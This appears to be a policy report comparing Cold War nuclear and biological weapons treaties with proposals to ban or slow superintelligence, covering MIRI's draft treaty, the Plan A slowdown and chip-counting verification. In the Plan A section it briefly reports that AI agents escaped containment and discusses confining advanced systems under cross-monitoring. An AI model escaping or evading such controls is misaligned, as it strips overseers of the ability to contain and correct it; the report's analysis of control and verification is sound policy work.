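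The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Radioactive fallout had alarmed people for years. In 1954, an American test in the Pacific had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed banning all tests, but couldn't agree on how often inspectors could investigate suspicious tremors. The Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The final negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before.

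Kennedy also worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they could share in peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

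The bargain was unequal because five countries could keep their weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the bargain became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today: those five; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to keep superintelligence from everyone else than to limit themselves. Countries left out of a bargain like that, such as Pakistan, would probably object.

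The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missiles in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). By then, each country could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Missile defences threatened that balance, because a country facing them would build more missiles to overcome them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore allowed each side only two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union could keep more launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them.

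Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads each missile carries. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. ControlAI acknowledges that SALT did not cut arsenals but argues that it led to treaties that did. That is plausible, although the first of those treaties came 15 years later.

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Within about three years, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors visited bases at short notice. Each side could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. Gromyko, who in 1946 had called the proposed inspections irreconcilable with sovereignty, was by then the Soviet head of state. The biggest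 change was Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. He wanted to spend less on the military and was far more open than earlier leaders.

The table also includes New START, a US–Russian treaty of 2010 that capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads.

| Agreement | Signed | Time since Hiroshima | Original parties | Means of checking | Status in December 2026 |
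|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963 | Almost 18 years | US, Soviet Union | Regular test messages | In use, with newer equipment |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 18 years, less a day | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Air samples, seismometers, satellites | In force |
| NPT | 1 July 1968 | Almost 23 years | US, Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of others | International inspections in non-nuclear states | In force |
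| ABM Treaty and SALT interim agreement | 26 May 1972 | Almost 27 years | US, Soviet Union | Satellites | Interim agreement expired in 1977; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 42 years | US, Soviet Union | Data exchanges, on-site inspections, satellites | Ended in 2019, after the US accused Russia of cheating |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | Almost 65 years | US, Russia | Data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year, satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

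Nuclear weapons have the best record in arms control, which makes them an unusually favorable case for comparison. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. For other weapons since the Second World War, it finds only two major ones, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe, and the agreement on conventional forces has since collapsed.

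Nuclear powers have also sometimes shared safety technology without a treaty. Ding (2024), summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, compared American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Bessent's proposed exchange of methods for testing AI models could face the same difficulty once officials moved beyond general advice.

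### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its checks had largely stopped before it expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a replacement. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement about what a replacement might contain.

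Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits in the meantime. Trump turned this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By December, Washington had not begun negotiations with Russia or China. The association campaigns for disarmament and sharply criticizes Trump, but other reports agree that no treaty talks are planned.

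Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and held a joint meeting with Putin the same day. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a vow that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985, as Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) pointed out. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable for the dialogue and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller.

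The Arms Control Association was unimpressed by the promise of a dialogue, because the three countries have held regular talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. On the five-level scale, the Shenzhen declaration reaches level 3 on nuclear weapons, about where the United States and China stand on AI. Anyone who proposes the nuclear treaties as a model for superintelligence has to explain why these governments would accept the kind of limits on AI that they no longer accept on nuclear weapons.

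### Do the same conditions exist for superintelligence?

Five conditions seem to have helped negotiators reach the nuclear agreements: the weapons had already done visible harm, the two sides were roughly equal, the agreements restricted things that could be counted, those things had little commercial value, and governments owned the technology. The evidence is limited because most of the agreements involved the same two governments. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing broad conclusions from the failure of 1946, which is only one case.

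Visible harm, including the recent destruction of Hiroshima, helped start the talks of 1946 but wasn't enough to make them succeed. The Cuban missile crisis had a faster effect, perhaps because it frightened the leaders themselves. They agreed to a hotline and a test ban within ten months, although they kept building weapons. No AI incident has been comparable so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Superintelligence is also a harder case because a treaty would come too late if people permanently lost control of one. A frightening accident with a weaker system would be most likely to help diplomacy if people managed to stop it, but no government can count on that happening.

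In 1963, the United States still had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but the two countries were roughly equal because Soviet weapons could have killed millions of Americans. The United States and China would be equally vulnerable to a superintelligence that nobody could control, whoever built it. But a leader who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" expects one side to end up safe and dominant. Limits on warheads were also easier to accept because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which improving AI would similarly stop being worthwhile.

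Nuclear negotiators often limited launchers rather than the warheads they feared most, because missile silos and submarines are large, take years to build and are easier to see. The closest equivalents for superintelligence are data centres and the chips inside them, since a trained model is a set of files that people can copy. A limit on chips could have the same weakness as SALT, under which the superpowers fitted more warheads to each missile. Developers could similarly find ways to get more capability from each chip.

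Few companies had much to lose when governments banned atmospheric tests or destroyed medium-range missiles. Nuclear power did have commercial value, but in the NPT governments promised to share the technology instead of restricting it. Even in 1946, when the nuclear industry barely existed, mining interests helped persuade Baruch to weaken the plan. AI is worth far more, and a model that writes software for customers may also be a step towards superintelligence. A bargain like the NPT's, which gave countries access to the useful technology in return for giving up the dangerous kind, might help, but only if experts could tell the two apart. Lilienthal's advisers misjudged this when they overestimated how safe denatured fuel was.

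Governments owned the bombs and missiles, so a leader who signed a treaty could mostly carry it out by giving orders. Private companies, however, build most frontier AI. This difference is partly a result of law, which can change. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership and control of the material used in bombs, which Wu describes as an unprecedented intrusion into private enterprise. Congress passed the act while Baruch was negotiating, and provided that an approved international agreement would override it wherever the two conflicted. A similar law for AI would meet much stronger resistance, because the companies already have investors, customers and supporters in Congress.

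Some conditions are more favourable now than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less incompatible economic systems, and neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on frontier AI.

Governments may fail to agree even when most of the conditions for agreement exist. The United States and Russia have roughly equal, state-owned arsenals, can count each other's missiles, and have decades of experience inspecting each other. They still let New START expire, because Washington wanted a treaty that included China, and China would not negotiate.

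## What does the ban on biological weapons show?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states, but none has a right to inspect another. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it on a huge scale almost from the start. Even so, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. Both supporters of a ban on superintelligence and people who think such a ban would be naive can find evidence in this history.

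### Why Nixon gave up a working weapon

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). The US Army developed its weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and tested them in the open air at Dugway in Utah. In 1967, scientists at Fort Detrick produced a usable biological warhead for a missile, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

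In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near Dugway. A nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, almost certainly killed them, but the accident drew public attention to biological weapons as well. After President Richard Nixon took office the next year, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called for an immediate review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

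On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate and limit its research to defence, such as immunisation. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The government extended the ban to toxins in February 1970 and destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

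That public explanation sounds a lot like today's fears about superintelligence, but the government also had more practical reasons. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. According to Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, Nixon privately saw little military use in them. He reportedly told the speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

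The other practical reason was the risk of proliferation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that the American programme was showing poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. A country that already had nuclear weapons had little to gain from that knowledge and a lot to lose if it spread.

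The United States gave up weapons that had some use. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of work had succeeded. American officials had decided that biological weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal, which made them fairly easy to give up. The United States could therefore act without waiting for a Soviet promise.

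### A ban that depends on purpose

Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which many armed forces wanted to keep, and presented a draft treaty in the summer of 1969. Only Canada had supported it before Nixon did. The order recording Nixon's decision, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately.

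The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning biological and chemical weapons together but gave way in 1971, and the two superpowers then submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Governments did not sign a comparable ban on chemical weapons until 1993.

Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The article does not explicitly prohibit using biological weapons, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war.

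The drafters defined the ban by purpose because the materials have legitimate uses. A laboratory needs live anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine, so a ban on the bacterium would have obstructed medicine. A list of forbidden germs would also have gone out of date as biology advanced. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes any that AI designs. Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would therefore largely repeat what governments have already promised. It could still add something if it placed duties on companies or included a way to check compliance.

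But inspectors can't see purpose. They can count the fermenters in a factory, but they can't tell from the fermenters alone what the owner plans to grow. Measuring how much of a germ a state holds helps only a little, because a small sample can grow into a large stock within days. Article I doesn't mention research, so a state can study dangerous germs and describe the work as defensive.

### Why there are no inspectors

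The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The final treaty has no such provision. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation, even an investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union generally refused inspections on its territory at the time, and Western governments doubted that biological inspections would work. They also thought the treaty was worth having without inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so the treaty required it to give up almost nothing more, and any Soviet restraint would be a gain. If the Soviet Union cheated, they expected American nuclear weapons to still deter an attack.

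States have used the complaint procedure only once. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was baseless, but a permanent member could veto an investigation even if the complaint against it were well founded.

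### The secret Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet leadership set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide a much larger weapons programme. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and included work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet scientists had told the leadership that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible. Some officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise.

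In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but Meselson, among others, found the Soviet explanation plausible. A team led by Meselson could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1994, the team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on a single day.

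The Sverdlovsk accident had dozens of victims, yet outsiders needed 15 years to establish what had happened. If a laboratory briefly lost control of an AI system, the only evidence might be in its own computer logs.

The most important evidence about the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Britain and the United States then pressed Gorbachev about it in private. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia let British and American experts visit some civilian sites but never opened its main military ones. American officials have said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

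### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet admission, the member states tried to add a system for checking compliance, which the treaty lacked. From 1995, they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the administration of President George W. Bush refused to support the protocol. It argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat, but could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

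Supporters answered that inspections did not have to catch every violation, because even a moderate risk of exposure would make a secret programme harder to run. Both arguments have some merit. The American argument is close to Coe and Vaynman's explanation that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal too much about the inspected country.

That September, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive, and it may have been. But if another country had done the same work in secret, Washington would probably have suspected a violation.

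The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks, although several delegations wanted to continue. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the Geneva meetings, notes that a few countries now want to require future bodies under the treaty to work by consensus too.

### The verification talks in 2025 and 2026

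Verification stayed off the agenda for about two decades. In 2022, the member states created a working group to propose ways of strengthening the convention, including "possible legally-binding measures", according to the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

In September 2025, Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel describes the convention as little more than a "gentleman's agreement" and thinks diplomats should use Trump's interest even if the technical idea is weak.

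AI could scan scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a secret programme. It would still struggle to tell what a programme was for, because the same equipment makes medicines and weapons. Fluegel found no expert who thought AI could solve verification by itself. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) raises the questions of whether governments would let a shared system train on classified information that might leak, and whether they would trust its conclusions if nobody could see how it had reached them. A state accused by such a system would also want to know who had built it.

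The United States has since said little about how its system would work. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, spoke about the proposal at a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical blog post by a long-standing participant in the meetings, reports that he suggested AI could help countries fill in voluntary reports, flag risky research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without linking it to AI.

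The working group did not finish its work that month. Russia's objections over how observers could take part also reduced the members' annual meeting to a single procedural day, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). China had just published a policy paper that called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Beijing thus publicly favours inspections for biology, but it has not offered the same for its AI laboratories.

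In February 2026, countries still disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding or whether some could be voluntary (CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026)). In August, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia had been objecting to other parts of the draft. On trade, some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)). The United States and China have much the same dispute over AI chips.

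By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if they could not agree on the rest, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on the 11th. In a video message, Guterres said that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years but still offered no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Even if the session succeeds, it will not create inspections. The draft proposes another working group to discuss possible verification measures.

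### How far does the comparison with AI go?

In both biology and AI, dangerous work is hard to separate from useful work. Data centres, for example, are as hard to classify as breweries. The technology analyst James Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that officials once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce germs for weapons.

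However, a ban based on purpose would not prevent loss of control. Article I is based on the assumption that the danger comes from people with hostile intentions. A company could build superintelligence to cure diseases and still lose control of it, so an AI treaty worded like Article I would permit the project. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to restrict what a system can do or how developers build it, whatever its purpose. That could make violations somewhat easier to judge, because inspectors would not have to guess at motives. But it would also ban work that many people want for good reasons, which the biological convention avoided doing.

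Governments also want AI more than they wanted biological weapons. Nixon gave up a weapon that the United States hardly needed, and the country still had nuclear weapons. Trump has said that whoever wins AI "wins", and no existing technology could replace the economic growth and military power that leaders expect from it. Different conditions favoured the nuclear agreements, in which states mostly limited weapons they valued and usually insisted on some way of checking compliance.

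One of Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons could also apply to superintelligence. The weapons were unattractive partly because they might harm the country that released them. If leaders came to believe that no one could control a superintelligence, building one would look similarly pointless, even to a state that wanted to dominate its rivals. But they would have to believe this about their own laboratories as well as their rivals'.

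Meselson's argument about cheap weapons is also relevant to AI. American laboratories spend enormous sums to discover methods that others can later copy for much less. A government worried about who might copy them would have a selfish reason to restrain its own research, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969. But the US government now tries to prevent copying mainly through export controls and secrecy.

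### Is an unverified ban better than none?

Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the convention is more successful than its weak institutions suggest. He writes that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, as many commentators had feared they would, and that the treaty was a major reason. No government now openly claims to have them. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme even from many of its own officials, and after Pasechnik exposed it, Britain and the United States could accuse Moscow of breaking a treaty it had signed. The convention also requires states to ban the weapons at home, and the United States made developing them a crime in 1990.

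It is hard to know how much of this success is due to the treaty. Lewis thinks biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and difficult to use, so many governments might have avoided them anyway. The Geneva Protocol is a harder test of whether a ban can hold without inspectors, because it also had none but covered chemical weapons, which armies found more useful. Iraq joined it in 1931 but used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s, when gas helped it on the battlefield. Other governments could see that Iraq was breaking the rule but did little about it.

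Critics of unverified bans can also point out that the United States destroyed its biological weapons while the Soviet Union built the largest programme in history. A country that complies with such a ban takes all the risk. In this case the risk was tolerable, because the Soviet weapons never gave Moscow a decisive advantage over the United States, which still had nuclear weapons.

A state that cheated on a superintelligence ban might gain far more than one that cheated on the biological weapons ban. About 17 years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. A secret AI project would probably need much less time to produce a lasting lead, if such a lead is possible. Many American officials would also expect an unverified ban to restrain their own companies more than China's, because American courts, journalists and employees are better able to expose a violation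 than their Chinese counterparts.

A weak ban on superintelligence could still do some good. AI companies need investors, staff and customers, who would be harder to find for an illegal project. Employees who reported a violation would have the law on their side. These effects would be much weaker against a government that had decided to cheat.

Members of the biological convention have had more than 50 years to add inspections, and they still have none, even after Russia admitted in the 1990s to the worst violation in the treaty's history. The convention is therefore a poor precedent for signing a simple ban on superintelligence first and adding inspections later, as supporters may hope to do.

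## What binding agreements on superintelligence have been proposed, and could they be checked?

Since 2025, campaigners and researchers have published several proposals for binding limits on superintelligence. The two with the most famous supporters are short appeals that leave the rules and inspections to governments. The two most detailed plans would count and monitor the specialised chips used to train AI. This monitoring could probably detect a large secret project today, but it would become less effective as developers learned to train capable models with fewer chips.

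### Two public appeals

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 and has since counted 134,015 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

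The one-sentence statement doesn't name the countries that would have to join or provide for inspections or penalties. A treaty based on it would also need someone to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. If governments decided, a country in the lead could argue that the consensus already existed, while its rivals denied it.

A month earlier, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that they would never permit, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments had not done so by early December. The organisers give examples but don't insist on any. One is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi largely accepted in Lima. Another is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

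Red lines on what AI systems can do might prevent a company from building superintelligence, depending on the wording, but red lines on how people use AI would not.

### A draft treaty, step by step

The most complete proposed agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with commentary and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

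The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this capability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above set limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the system. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

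The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must submit their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal. For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10^23.

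These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for safe purposes, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

One objection is that the largest training runs have used several hundred times the proposed maximum computation without causing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and that better methods make models more capable with the same amount of computation.

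The next step is to register the chips. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.

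Inspectors would also watch the factories that make AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. The draft treaty's text allows 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix expects the search for the smallest ones to take about two years.

The draft also restricts research, because developers could otherwise improve AI without using more chips. The restrictions cover research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

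Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Interviewing a few hundred people looks feasible. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group with a new idea might need only ordinary computers. The research ban would also restrict academic freedom far more than limiting data centres would.

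If a member suspected a violation, it could request an inspection. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

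The Council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the country give up hardware or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Since each of the two leading powers could veto findings against itself, enforcement between them would in practice be close to deterrence by sabotage, because it would depend on what each could discover and destroy on its own.

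The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter. This justification is doubtful because the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that haven't joined it. A strike on a non-member's data centre would probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that was leaving to race to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to cooperate. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

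They accept that governments aren't ready for the agreement, and that it would give up America's lead and delay useful AI. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, followed by confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The US–China incident channel would fit into the early stages. Neither government has publicly agreed to the disclosures or the advance notice.

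### Plan A: slow down together, then continue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries within a deal among all major powers.

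*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains the terms. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. AI companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with models about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and spend roughly a decade using those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little say.

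According to the essay, China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Washington might refuse for the same reason. To discourage either side from breaking the deal, Plan A would keep each country's newest computers where the other could reach them.

Plan A doesn't aim for a permanent halt because it predicts that the deal will eventually fall apart. It cites New START, which expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted only a few years. A longer pause would also give a hidden project more time to catch up.

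Until researchers solved the safety problem, Plan A would rely mainly on keeping the genius-level systems confined. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each system. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, which is a reason to doubt such barriers, although Plan A's would be much stronger.

The plan could make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, because it would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 but let computing capacity keep growing. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, countries would resume the race with 10,000 times as much compute. A long halt under MIRI's draft has less of this problem, because the Executive Council could limit how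 many AI chips factories make each year.

Plan A would cap growth, but countries could still quadruple their production of robots and chips every year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that these production quotas will be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious level at which the two countries would settle.

### An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency

In May 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. This agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how companies used the systems. The next month, Guterres said he was favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

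This proposal is for an institution, and governments would still need a treaty setting out what it would enforce. The agency might do work like that of the technical body in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. An AI agency could use much of the same equipment, but finding out what a chip was calculating would be harder than weighing and measuring uranium, as nuclear inspectors can do.

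The IAEA also mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An agency for superintelligence would have to inspect the two most powerful countries first, and would depend on both for money and intelligence. It couldn't force them to comply, and neither can the IAEA, which has to refer serious violations to the Security Council.

### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

A larger cluster could be used to break the rules more quickly, but another country could find it more easily. The table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format. The power figures count 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

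| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips | Most useful methods for another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | 70 kilowatts | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
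| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |

Chip counts would begin with the manufacturers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make them. These companies already keep sales records, and the US government already licenses exports, but there is no shared international register.

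Smuggling makes the records incomplete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Gizmodo cited a Financial Times estimate that about $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Foreign sales records also don't cover the chips China makes itself.

Satellites can already detect large data centres, their substations and the heat they give off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. A government could hide a data centre inside a factory that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. The power use of a site with fewer than about 1,000 chips doesn't stand out.

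Inspectors who entered a data centre would recognise it immediately, but no agreement yet lets one country's inspectors into another's AI facilities. Governments have good reason to fear what foreign inspectors would learn there.

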